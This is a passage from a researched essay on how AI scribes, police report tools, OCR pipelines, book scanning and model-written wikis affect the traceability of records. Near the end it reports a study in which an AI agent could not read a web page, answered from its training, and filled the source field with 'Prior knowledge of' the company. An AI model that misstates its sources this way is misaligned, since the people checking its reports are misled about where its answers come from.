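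NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, as edited in June 2026, also lets an organisation delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The organisation must pause deletion if a patient asks for a copy of their data. The monitoring exception is important because, as Fox and colleagues note, other NHS England guidance requires organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually. An auditor who has only the signed notes cannot check whether they match what people said.

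Britain's medicines regulator does not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Fox and colleagues point out that this decision depends on the clinician's review, whose success rate is unknown. By August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had gone no further than a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices.

### The case for deletion

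The recording of a consultation contains far more than the note, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives and anything the doctor chose to leave out. British and European data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Once the clinician has signed the note, the recording is no longer needed to draft it. Suppliers also usually store the recordings, so a leak at one supplier could expose the patients of many clinics.

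Some patients don't want a recording at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with outside companies. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Jose Saucedo alleges that Sharp HealthCare in San Diego recorded his appointment without his consent. According to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a company's guide to the case, Sharp told him that the audio would stay on its supplier's servers for about 30 days and that Sharp could not delete it sooner.

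Hospitals also fear lawsuits. Goodman and Morgan think this is the main reason hospitals delete transcripts, and that they keep them long enough for editing but delete them before a patient's lawyer would normally ask for them. Deletion protects the hospital more than the patient, and it may not protect the hospital reliably, because a recording can also clear a doctor. Patients increasingly record visits on their phones, and a hospital that has deleted its own copy can't challenge an edited one.

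A better argument for deletion is that doctors have never kept recordings, so a clinic that deletes the audio still has what it always had, a note signed by somebody who was in the room. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, wants the medical record to remain a clean statement of clinical reasoning, with drafts and system logs under separate rules. But the argument from tradition assumes that reviewing a draft is as reliable as writing a note. A doctor writing from memory has to recall each fact, while one reading a fluent draft can agree with it without recalling anything. Delegates at a workshop held by the British regulator worried that clinicians would check less as a product proved reliable.

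Recordings also have uses beyond correcting errors. Goodman and Morgan imagine a patient whose back pain feels "like fire across the side", hurts to touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The AI note records only musculoskeletal pain and recommends physiotherapy, leaving out the clues that point to shingles without a rash. With thousands of transcripts, researchers could study how patients describe a disease before anyone diagnoses it. Some suppliers keep de-identified transcripts and audio to build products, so they can learn from conversations that the hospitals have deleted.

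### Compromises

A 30-day retention window gives patients enough time to object if they read the note online and the clinic has told them about the deadline. It won't help a patient who learns years later, when a doctor withholds aspirin, that the note records an allergy they never had.

Software could check every note against its transcript before deletion, much as American agencies validate scans before shredding paper. Fox and colleagues report from related work that AI checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at spotting content a scribe had added or altered, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 at spotting missing content. The checks would therefore catch many examinations that the scribe invented but miss most of the symptoms it left out.

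A hospital could also keep a random sample of recordings, with consent, and delete the rest. Suppose a hospital with 100,000 visits a year has people compare 1,000 recordings with the signed notes and finds serious errors in five. The true rate is probably between 0.16% and 1.16%, or 160 to 1,160 wrong notes a year. The hospital would know whether its sign-off works, but it could correct only those five notes. It should draw the sample after the clinicians have signed, so that nobody can take extra care over the sampled notes. Nabla's 2024 arrangement would not have provided a fair sample, because the clinician chose which visits to store.

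Goodman and Morgan also suggest permanently removing identities from transcripts. A hospital could still compare the transcripts with anonymized notes to measure errors, but it could no longer trace an error to the patient it affects.

Giving the recording to the patient answers most of the privacy argument, since the information is mainly the patient's. IPCSG advises its members to record their own visits with the doctor's agreement, which eleven American states require by law. But people who are very ill or uncomfortable with technology are the least likely to do it. A hospital could give each patient a copy and keep only a checksum, which reveals nothing about the conversation. If the patient later disputed the note, a matching checksum would prove that nobody had edited the file.

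### Police reports

Police departments that use AI to write reports keep the recording as evidence, but until recently many had no copy of what the software first wrote. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, which writes a report from a camera's audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can add details by speaking or typing before the software writes the draft. Where the audio lacks information, the software may leave a marked gap for the officer to fill. The officer then edits the draft and signs a statement that the report matches their recollection.

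Axon has tried to make officers read the drafts. A department can set the software to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and the officer can't submit the report until they are deleted. The department can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. An officer who finds and deletes the absurd sentences has at least skimmed the draft, but could still miss a wrong street name.

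In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on records from dozens of police agencies. It found that when a report contained an error or biased language, no record showed whether the officer or the AI was responsible. Axon's defence, in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, was that police have traditionally saved only the final, approved report. Clinics make the same appeal to tradition, and it has a similar weakness here, because the drafts that officers used to discard were at least their own work.

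Footage can show that a report is wrong but not how the error got there. Suppose a report describes a suspect reaching for his waistband, and the video shows that he didn't. If the officer added this, he may have lied. If the software added it, he signed the report without checking it properly. A court deciding whether to believe the rest of his testimony would want to know which happened.

California addressed this with SB 524, which became law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025). Under *Penal Code section 13663*, an agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that its facts are true. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat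 a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said.

Axon responded with a setting, due for release in December 2025, that saves the original draft. It is off by default and available only in the United States. A lawyer with both versions can see what the officer changed, but not always where the draft's contents came from. Axon doesn't store the details that officers speak or type in beforehand, although its log records whether they gave any. If the footage doesn't support the draft's mention of the waistband, the officer may have supplied it or the software may have invented it.

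The California law requires agencies to keep a record of which footage they used, but it doesn't itself require them to keep the footage for as long as the report. Axon's guide advises departments that keep some reports longer than the evidence not to use the option that deletes drafts along with the footage. Once the footage is gone, a department that follows this advice can still compare the report with the draft, but it can no longer check either against what was recorded.

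## Provenance: scanned books and machine-read text in training data

Someone scans a page, software extracts the text, other software cleans and filters it, and an AI model is trained on the result along with billions of other pages. If the model later repeats a mistake, anyone tracing its source has to work back through all those steps.

Provenance is the documented history of where a piece of data came from and what people or software did to it. Suppose a model gives too large a dose for an old sedative, and its developer suspects the training corpus, the collection of text from which the model learned. The developer would need to know four things about the passage:

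| Part of the history | Invented example | Mistake it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy | A 1934 printing of a drug handbook, from one library's shelf | A printer's error that the 1936 printing corrected |
| Which scan | Page 212, photographed in 2009 | A fraction hidden in the fold between two pages |
| Which text-recognition system | The program and its version | A ¼ misread as a ½ |
| Which filters | Software that removed headings and repeated text | A children's dose that lost the heading "Children" |

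Corpus builders often filter out pages whose text looks garbled. This removes a page full of words like "Trantcr" but keeps one where a vision-language model changed "Tranter" to "Turner". The errors that remain are therefore mostly plausible ones, which nobody can find without the original page.

### From page image to training text

Many scanned pages reach a corpus as PDF files. A PDF stores which characters or pictures go where on a page, but often not the order in which to read them, and a scanned page may be nothing but a picture. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, presented free software from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle that turns such files into plain text:

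1. The software makes an image of each page.
2. It collects any text that the PDF already contains, with its position on the page, as a guide for the model.
3. A vision-language model generates the page's text in reading order, leaving out running headers and footers.
4. The software joins the pages and saves the text with the name of the PDF and a list of which stretch of text came from which page.

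The team trained the model on GPT-4o's transcriptions of 260,000 pages from more than 100,000 PDFs, so the model learned to imitate those transcriptions, including any mistakes. Converting a million pages costs about $190, or about six cents for a 300-page book.

The saved text contains no images but links to them. The links are useful only if the developer keeps the PDFs. A developer who has kept them could extract the text again with the second version of olmOCR, which the institute released in October 2025.

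FinePDFs, a dataset that the AI company Hugging Face published in September 2025, is better documented than most. It contains the text of about 475 million PDFs, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One program extracted the text from PDFs that had it embedded, and a vision-language model read the rest. Each document's entry lists its web address, its place in the archive, the program that extracted the text and where each page ends. Anyone who doubts a number can find out which software read it and look for the original file.

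This link has two weak points. First, for years Common Crawl cut files off at one megabyte, and many scanned documents are larger. Hugging Face downloaded many of the truncated files again from the original websites, so checking them may depend on the website still having the file. Second, libraries often store the OCR output for older scans as an invisible layer of text behind each page image, so that readers can search it. FinePDFs names the program that extracted this layer, but not the OCR program that produced the text, and any errors in it, years earlier.

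### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Several language models have produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist. The phrase started in the invisible text layer of a scanned article on bacterial cell walls, which the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed in two columns in 1959. On one page, the word "vegetative", which describes bacteria that are growing and not dormant as spores, is in the left column, level with "electron microscopy" in the right. The software that digitised the page read straight across the gap and joined them.

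The phrase later turned up in new scientific papers. In February 2025, Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research errors and fraud, reported that people who hunt for bogus papers had traced it to the 1959 page. An Elsevier journal first defended the phrase as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, and later published a correction.

Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology then tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase. In *The Conversation* in April 2025, they described giving models snippets from the 1950s articles to complete. GPT-3 regularly continued them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The then-current GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced it. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source.

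This is good evidence that the misread text, or something close to it, was in GPT-3's training data, because a model would otherwise be unlikely to continue a 1950s sentence that way. OpenAI has not published that data, so the researchers could not confirm this by searching it for the phrase.

The OCR error can't explain every use of "vegetative electron microscopy". Two papers by Iranian scientists used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before any language model is likely to have suggested it. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a translator could easily turn "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, into the nonsense phrase. Models may have learned it from the OCR error, the translation error, or both, and then passed it on to authors who used them to write or translate.

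People could work this out because the 1959 pages survive, in bound volumes and as page images online. The image shows two columns, which makes the mistake obvious, and in this case nobody needed to consult the printed volumes. The text alone would have been much harder to diagnose. Every word in the phrase appears on the page and is spelled correctly, so a spell-checker would find nothing wrong, and a reader without the page might take the phrase for a forgotten laboratory method, as a journal in effect did.

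### Project Panama

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept scans of millions of books and discarded the paper originals. An internal planning document called the programme, Project Panama, "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world", according to Price (2026), an extract from the *Washington Post*'s January 2026 report on newly unsealed court documents. According to the same document, the company did not want the work to become known. Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars buying the books and cutting them up. It often bought them in batches of tens of thousands, from sellers such as Better World Books and World of Books. One scanning supplier's proposal covered 500,000 to two million books in six months, according to Saueurs, in *Project Panama*.

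The most reliable account of what happened to the books Anthropic had scanned is *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup's ruling in a copyright case that three authors brought in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Both sides agreed on the facts. Suppliers stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and discarded the paper. Each book became a PDF with machine-readable text and an image of every page, including the covers of softcover books. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books and planned to keep the files "forever".

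Keeping the scanned images makes errors much easier to recover from than keeping only the text. If the text recognition misread a page, Anthropic can process the image again. At olmOCR's price, reprocessing two million 300-page books would cost about $114,000, a tiny fraction of what the company spent to acquire them. If a feeder pulled two sheets through at once and skipped a page, the company would need another copy of the book, which it could usually buy.

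Text becomes harder to trace to its original page when a book enters training. Alsup described how Anthropic picked sets of books from its library, with different sets for different models, and made a cleaned copy of each book without headers, footers and page numbers. It then converted the text into numbers for the model. When the authors asked which library copies Anthropic had copied again and for what purpose, it replied that it could not count all its copying, even for training alone. It handed over a spreadsheet showing what some training sets contained, but later took it back.

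| | FinePDFs | Anthropic's scanned books |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the source | Web address and place in a public archive | The company's own catalogue |
| Page images | In the archive or on the original website | In the same PDF as the text |
| Software that read the page | Partly named, for each document | Not named in the ruling |
| Page divisions in the training text | Recorded | Printed page numbers removed |
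| Who can check a passage | Anyone | The company |

Anthropic has the better images, and may well have better records than the ruling describes, but nobody outside the company can use them.

### The ruling on fair use

American copyright law allows some copying without permission if a court finds it to be "fair use", which judges decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Alsup gave separate answers for three things Anthropic had done:

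| Conduct | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on copies of books | Yes | The models generate new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books |
| Replacing purchased paper books with scans | Yes | The scans saved space and were searchable, and each took the place of one paper copy |
| Downloading over seven million pirated books for a permanent library | No | Anthropic could have paid for them |

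Destroying the paper copies helped Anthropic on the second question. "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other," Alsup wrote. Courts had allowed copying in earlier cases even when it added at least one copy, and he found Anthropic's case clearer because the number of copies had not increased. The destruction also helped under the third factor, because it left no surplus copy. It also mattered that Anthropic had not shared the scans outside the company.

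Archivists consider destroying the original the dangerous step in a replacement, but the judge counted it in the company's favour. These views are compatible because copyright protects authors from unpaid copies, and a shredded book can't compete with a new one. Neither side had a reason to test whether the scan was a good copy, which is a separate question.

SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), an anonymous essay, argues that the law therefore rewards destruction, because a company that scans a book and keeps it ends up with two copies and a weaker defence. The incentive exists, but the essay probably overstates its strength. Google returned library books intact after scanning them and still won its fair use case. A company that kept its paper books could rely on the Google decisions, or argue that it made the scans for training. But Google's use was a search tool, and Alsup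 rejected Anthropic's argument that its whole library was part of training. A company that wants a general library and wants to be sure of winning in court therefore has a reason to destroy its paper copies. Speed is a stronger reason, because loose sheets go through an automatic feeder, while a bound book needs a person or a robot to turn the pages.

The ruling may also lead companies to destroy more copies of the same book. Because Alsup relied on the scans staying inside the company, companies that pool their scans can't count on the same defence. Each company that wants a book has to buy its own copy, and may destroy it. If a local history has twelve copies left on the second-hand market, one purchase hardly matters, but eight purchases would leave four.

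The decision came from one district judge and doesn't bind other courts. No appeals court reviewed it, because Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covers about 500,000 works, all from the pirated collections, so its list of titles doesn't show which books Anthropic bought and scanned.

Other countries may take a different view. Germany's association of publishers and booksellers holds that scanning a book without permission breaches copyright whatever the purpose, according to the essay *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*.

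### Reports that the last copies are gone

In the summer of 2026, the story of Project Panama merged with a more alarming one, that AI companies were pulping the last surviving copies of rare books. TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity?* reported that companies were destroying "ultra-rare books" so that nobody else could read them. Its evidence was that booksellers had told another outlet, 404 Media, that some of the books had very few surviving copies, but it named none of the books. It also described ISBNdb, a book database company, as a supplier of printed books to AI developers. ISBNdb had advertised such a service, but 404 Media reported that after the coverage the company said it had "never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and that the page advertising the service was a test of market interest.

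There is much better evidence that another large company, Amazon, cuts up books. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, a blog post by Willison (2026) about 404 Media's investigation, reports that in July 2026 a bookseller received an order for around 1,000 books and agreed to hide a tracking device in one of them. The book went to an Amazon site in Las Vegas. Employees there say their only work is cutting the bindings off books, scanning them and destroying the paper, according to 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*. The tracked book and the employees' accounts together make a strong case that Amazon does this.

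The investigation's findings are not evidence that Amazon destroys last copies, despite the word "rare" in the headline. Amazon's staff scan each book's ISBN, the number that identifies a published edition. In a passage from the investigation quoted by FlowingData, a bookseller says the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. Publishers began using ISBNs around 1970, so a buyer working from a list of them won't order an eighteenth-century pamphlet.

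The Dutch bookseller Pieter de Vries received a list of 3,001 titles from a company called 2077AI. Sataua (2026) found in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* that most dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier and Routledge. A bookseller in Houston described large orders of ordinary non-fiction from the 1970s to the 1990s, including an out-of-date guide to Denver and a manual for a defunct word processor. Susan Benne, who directs the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America, told Commonwealth News Service (*Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*) that she and other members had seen the stories online but had not heard of anyone buying rare books solely to train AI. Anthropic told Sataua that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

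Most of the buyers placing mass orders for used books remain unknown. In August, Alex Reisner concluded in *The Atlantic* that nobody knew how many of the orders came from AI companies or whether the buyers would destroy the books (*Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World*, 2026). Zoom Books, a Canadian company that placed many of the orders, says it resells books and recycles only what it can't sell, but it won't name its customers. In December, booksellers in several countries were still receiving mass orders from buyers they often couldn't identify, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026).

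The claim about last copies may be true but is unsupported. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, described in Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026), advocacy groups said only that companies could destroy rare books forever. The risk is probably highest for books that have an ISBN but a tiny print run, such as a self-published village history or a specialist monograph. National libraries are entitled to copies of most published books, but small publishers don't always send them. To test the claim, someone would need to search library catalogues for other copies of the titles on the buyers' lists.

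### Arguments for and against cutting up books

The first defence of cutting up books to scan them is that the buyer owns them and has no duty to preserve them. Ken Gloss, who owns a bookshop in Boston, told Commonwealth News Service that people recycle or dispose of books every day and that what buyers do with theirs is up to them. When thousands of other copies exist, almost nothing is lost by cutting up one, and the company keeps the text and an image of every page. Some of these books had gone unsold for years and might have been recycled anyway.

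That defence is strong for common books in ordinary condition but weaker for a copy containing something no other copy has. Owners write in margins, paste in bookplates and leave letters between the pages, and booksellers pencil in codes that show where a copy has been. If the supplier scanned every page, the scan would keep most of the writing, but not the sewing or the paper, and probably not a loose letter. These are significant properties to a historian of reading, although not to a company that wants text. *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books* adds that a 1991 software manual is evidence of what ordinary people bought and read, and that nobody is counting how many copies remain.

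Hana Lee Goldin, a librarian, also argues in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (2026) that no record shows which titles Anthropic took, so nobody can prove or trace a loss. Anthropic's catalogue is such a record, but it isn't public, so her objection holds for anyone outside the company. Publishing a list of titles would take little effort and would settle most of the argument about rare books. The company might reasonably fear that the list would lead to more lawsuits, though a court has already found this part of its conduct lawful.

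Goldin also objects that nobody outside the company can check a private scan. This matters little while other copies of the book exist, because a reader who doubts what a model says about it can borrow a copy. If no other copies exist, the private PDF is the only source, and even a perfect scan is no use to the public. Her objection is only as strong as the claim about last copies, which is weak now but could become stronger as more companies buy books.

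Before cutting a book, a buyer could, at little expense, look it up in a shared library catalogue and set it aside if few libraries hold it. This check would miss a rare annotation in a common book, but it would catch nearly all the cases people fear most. Elon Musk has said that he asked his company's AI team to preserve rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way".

### The Statement of Shared Practice

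AI developers increasingly ask libraries and archives for access to letters, diaries, photographs and other material that has no second copy on the market. Eleven institutions responded in 2026 with a joint commitment, developed after an Association of Research Libraries session that drew representatives of more than 42 institutions, according to WashU Libraries' *Statement of Shared Practice on AI Training Models and Archival Collections*. The University of Virginia Library coordinated the commitment under its dean, Leo Lo.

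The *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) starts from the claim that training a general AI model on a collection "is a disposition decision, not an access decision". Archivists use "disposition" for what finally happens to a record, such as destruction or transfer to another owner. Reading a letter leaves it unchanged, but on this view training absorbs it into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. This cannot be undone with current methods, cuts the link between knowledge and its source, and leaves the library with no say over later uses.

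Signatories make six commitments:

1. They sort requests into four kinds (retrieval, fine-tuning, general training and evaluation) and require the developer to say which applies and how it will keep to it.
2. They treat an offer to pay for digitisation and a request for training rights as separate agreements.
3. Before agreeing, they find out whether the system can link its output to the source material, and whether the library can have its material removed.
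4. They prefer retrieval, in which the model looks up documents that stay under the library's control.
5. They examine requests for broad commercial training more strictly and presume against approval, but each institution decides for itself.
6. They share the kinds of requests and terms they receive in a confidential ledger that leaves out prices.

The second commitment matters because a library with fragile, unscanned papers and no budget may find it hard to refuse free scanning. Separate agreements let it accept the scans without giving up the training rights.

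The claim about irreversibility is right about the weights. Nobody can find the numbers in a trained model that came from one diary, and the only sure way to remove the diary's influence is to retrain the model without it. The claim is weaker for provenance, because a developer that keeps its corpus, with a source listed for every document, can still search it. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool, released in 2025, does this for the institute's own models by finding places in the training text with the same wording as a passage of model output. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage there, and a paraphrase may produce no match, but some link to the source remains. How much remains depends largely on which records the developer chooses to keep, which is a good reason for the third commitment.

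"Disposition" also suggests more loss than takes place. After training, the library still has the diary, and a scholar can compare the model's output with the original. The library does give up control over a copy, which can be serious if a donor set conditions or a community regards the material as private. This loss differs from pulping a book, which destroys the paper but raises no question of control.

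Some libraries have chosen to take part through the Institutional Data Initiative, based at Harvard, which helps them prepare historic collections for AI with money from Microsoft and OpenAI. Its first dataset covers more than 394 million scanned pages, according to *AI chatbots need more books to learn from*. The dataset includes each volume's OCR text and catalogue details, and Harvard still has the books. Aristana Scourtas, who manages research at Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab, describes the aim as moving some power back to libraries. These are published books in the public domain, so the initiative doesn't conflict with the Statement, which excludes widely held published works. That exclusion also covers the books in Project Panama.

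The Statement is voluntary and runs for 12 months from 3 April 2026. Signatories plan to meet by February 2027 to decide whether to renew it. The commitments apply only when a developer asks. Many archives have already put digitised collections on open websites, where anyone's software can copy them without a request, and a library would usually have no way of knowing. If the copies went into a dataset as well documented as FinePDFs, the library could at least search the dataset for its own web address.

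## Traceability: checking what models write into knowledge bases

A fact is traceable if a reader can get from it to the exact place in a preserved source that supports it. A library that finds its own web address in a training dataset has traced a file, which is not exact enough for someone who doubts one sentence in an AI answer.

A citation doesn't guarantee traceability. It may name a 400-page book without a page number, a web page that has since disappeared, or a passage about something else. It may also lead to text that another model wrote, which is the hardest problem to notice because that text can fully support the claim and still be wrong. Even a claim that can be traced to its original record may be false, because the record may contain a clerk's mistake.

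### One wrong dose

In the invented hospital, the software extracted the inked ½ grain from Annie Tranter's card but not the nurse's pencilled ¼. Suppose the hospital loads its database into a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking things such as a patient and a drug. One model then writes summaries of the graph, and another answers questions from the summaries.

| Stage | Statement | What a reader can check without the scan | What a link to the scan adds |
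|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Dose: ½ grain | Whether the field has a sensible value | The ½, the pencilled ¼ and the initials |
| Graph | Annie Tranter received phenobarbitone, ½ grain | Whether the graph matches the database | The same marks on the card |
| Summary | Patients on Ward 6 received half a grain at night | Whether the summary matches the graph | How many cards the claim rests on |
| Answer | The usual night dose in 1956 was half a grain | Whether the summary supports the answer | The superseded dose behind the "usual" one |

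The extract, the graph and the answer all pass their checks when the scan is missing, and the answer has a citation that supports it. The summary might fail if somebody notices that the word "patients" is based on only one patient, but correcting that would still leave the wrong dose.

With the scan, a reader can see both doses in a few seconds. The hospital can then correct the field and, if each stage recorded its sources, find the summaries and answers that depend on it. If even one stage fails to do this, for example because the summarising model drops the card numbers, later answers can't be traced to the cards, even though the scans still exist. A summary of 40 cards also needs 40 links, and a reader will probably open only a few.

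Most readers won't open the source links. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. But links are still useful to a relative who doubts a surname, or to an auditor who checks a hundred answers at random.

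Knowledge systems differ in how much they let such a person check:

| Design | What a reader can open | What the reader still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from model weights alone | Nothing | Which text the model learned the fact from |
| Retrieval of stored passages | The passages that the system gave the model | Transcription errors, if the passage has no scan, and passages that the search missed |
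| Knowledge graph | The fact, and its reference if it has one | Wording and context that the graph has no place for |
| Model-written encyclopedia or wiki | The page, and whatever it cites | What the model changed or left out when it wrote the page |

### Answers from model weights

A model that answers without looking anything up has no document to link to. If it gives a reference, it generates the reference in the same way as the rest of the answer. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned users of its archives about such references, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* describes chatbots that invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that have never existed. It adds that a failed search for such a reference doesn't mean that the ICRC is withholding information. The archivists evidently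 expect users to suspect this, and a plausible reference to a file that nobody can find looks like a missing file.

The notice also goes too far in claiming that these tools always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists. Models sometimes decline to answer, and one connected to the ICRC's catalogue could report that a search found nothing. But a model working from its weights can't tell whether information is missing from the archive or only from its own knowledge.

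In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured how much of a model's unaided knowledge a reader could confirm. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle the other 30.5%. About 98% of the claims that Wikipedia settled were right, which is impressive for a small model with no access to documents. Many of the unsettled claims may be right too, but a reader would have to research them from scratch to find out which.

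The project website described in *LLMPEDIA* (2026) gives an unusual amount of detail about how each article was made. One panel on every page shows which earlier article led to it, and another shows how many of its links survived filtering. These panels record the article's provenance but give no evidence for its claims.

### Stored passages

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages that a search finds, can greatly reduce errors. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) gives results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one right answer each. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly without search, and a version with web search answered 90% correctly. The test favours search because its writers chose questions whose answers people could find on the web. The libraries that signed the Statement of Shared Practice prefer retrieval because the documents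 stay under their control.

Retrieval also keeps more of the original wording than extraction does. If the hospital searched transcriptions of its cards instead of database fields, the passage about Annie Tranter would at least contain both doses.

Tests of AI assistants that remember past conversations compare originals with extracts more directly. *KV-LTM* (2026) collects several. In a Salesforce test with fewer than 150 conversations, a model that received all of them in full scored 70–82%, while Mem0, a product that extracts and stores facts from conversations, scored 30–45%. Mem0's researchers found a smaller gap on another test, about 73 for the full conversations and 67 for Mem0. The best retrieval system in that test scored only about 61, so good extraction can beat poor retrieval. Both companies sell AI products, but Mem0's result deserves some trust because it counts against its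 own product. Giving a model everything works only for small collections, though, and would be impossible with a million hospital cards for every question.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph works well for questions that need many facts at once, such as how many patients on Ward 6 received a particular drug. It can also be very traceable, because each fact can have its own reference. Wikidata, the free database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, lets editors attach a source to each statement.

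*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) shows how errors remain in a knowledge base when nobody checks its entries. The researchers wrote test questions from Wikidata entries on obscure subjects, then compared the entries with Wikipedia and primary sources. About three-quarters of the company headquarters were out of date. Roku, for example, was still listed in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. For some sculptures, the "creator" field named the foundry that cast the bronze, so Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* was credited to Susse Frères.

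These rates don't apply to Wikidata as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose obscure facts. The foundry error is more instructive here. Some record correctly connected Susse Frères with the sculpture, but the graph listed the foundry as its creator. Like the hospital's single dose field, the "creator" field couldn't distinguish the sculptor from the foundry. A reader can see which name is the sculptor's in a museum's catalogue entry, but the graph alone gives no sign of the error.

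### Encyclopedias and wikis that models write

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia in October 2025. Its Grok model writes the articles and chooses the citations, and readers can suggest corrections but not edit. The articles have plenty of references, so Grokipedia is a good test of the difference between citing and tracing.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of Grokipedia's text was highly derivative of Wikipedia, but that it cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. It cited sites such as Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, dozens of times. Some articles cited conversations with the Grok chatbot. These links work, and the linked text may match the claim exactly, but it is another statement by the same family of models.

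In *Epistemic Substitution* (2025, revised October 2026), Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert classified nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles. Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic and journalistic sources, and more on user-generated content and publications from think tanks and campaigning organisations. The researchers note that their source categories are not quality ratings. Neither study tested whether the cited sources support the articles, which matters most for traceability.

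Saeed and Razniewski provide some indirect evidence. On 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects, the articles that GPT-5 mini wrote from memory scored as more factual than Grokipedia's. A model judged the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia and a list of selected websites, so Grokipedia got no credit for true claims found only in other sources. Even so, Grokipedia's thousands of references evidently did not make it more accurate than a small model with no references.

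Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, proposed a more traceable design in April 2026. spokes-wiki's *LLM Wiki (gist)* summarises it as three layers:

1. A folder of raw sources, which the model reads but never changes.
2. A wiki of linked pages, which the model writes and updates.
3. A file of instructions on how to organise the wiki.

When the user adds a document, the model works the document's contents into the existing pages. It also checks the wiki for faults from time to time. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Newton describes adopting the idea for his reporting on technology companies.

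The design's best feature is that it leaves the source folder untouched. If a page is wrong, the owner can check the source, and a better model can later rebuild the whole wiki, just as the Luxembourg library re-read its newspapers. But *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) points out that queries go to the wiki instead of the sources. The model that answers a question may therefore never open the folder, and a reader can reach the source only if the page links to it.

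Several systems from 2026 build in such links. In *TrajWiki* (2026), each page of an assistant's memory lists the message histories behind it, down to the raw messages. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) also uses the sources to find errors. Ordinary code checks new pages for structural problems, such as links to pages that don't exist, and a model compares their content with the source passages. The system finds the cause of each error and adds a rule against it to its instructions for later pages. One cause it lists is over-generalising from a source passage, which is how one patient's dose became a statement about Ward 6. All of this depends on the owner keeping the source files in the folder after building the wiki.

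*Beyond Memory* (2026) shows how such records help when something goes wrong. An AI agent was answering a fixed set of questions about manufacturers from their websites. In the source field for one answer, it wrote "Prior knowledge of" followed by the company's name. It had been unable to read the page and had answered from its training. A program that only checked whether the source field was filled in would have passed the answer.

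The researchers then doubted their earlier experiments too. Their wiki had kept the answer to every question in each run, so one of them could search the old answers for similar phrases without rerunning anything. Some claims about how many questions the system could answer were inflated, and the team corrected them. Their main finding, that one set of questions works for different manufacturers, still held.

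A wiki also goes out of date. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) gives the example of a medical knowledge base that misses a drug recall or a new dosing guideline overnight. A dated link lets a reader notice this. But each time the model updates the page, it may change something that was right.

### What repeated rewriting does

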